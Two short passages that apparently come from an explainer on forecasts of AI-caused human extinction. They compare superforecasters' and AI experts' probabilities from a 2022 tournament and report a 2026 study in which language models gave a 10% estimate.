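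Experienced forecasters have given much lower figures. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters, who had excellent records on earlier questions, gave a median probability of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and AI experts gave 3%. Some of the difference from the surveys comes from the wording, since the surveys also counted people permanently losing power without dying out. The superforecasters had given AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI reached it in July 2025. That is a reason to trust their extinction forecast less, though it doesn't make the forecast wrong.

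*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. Their figure of 10% lies between the researchers' median and mean. It adds little independent evidence, because the models learned from what people have written about AI, including years of argument about this probability.
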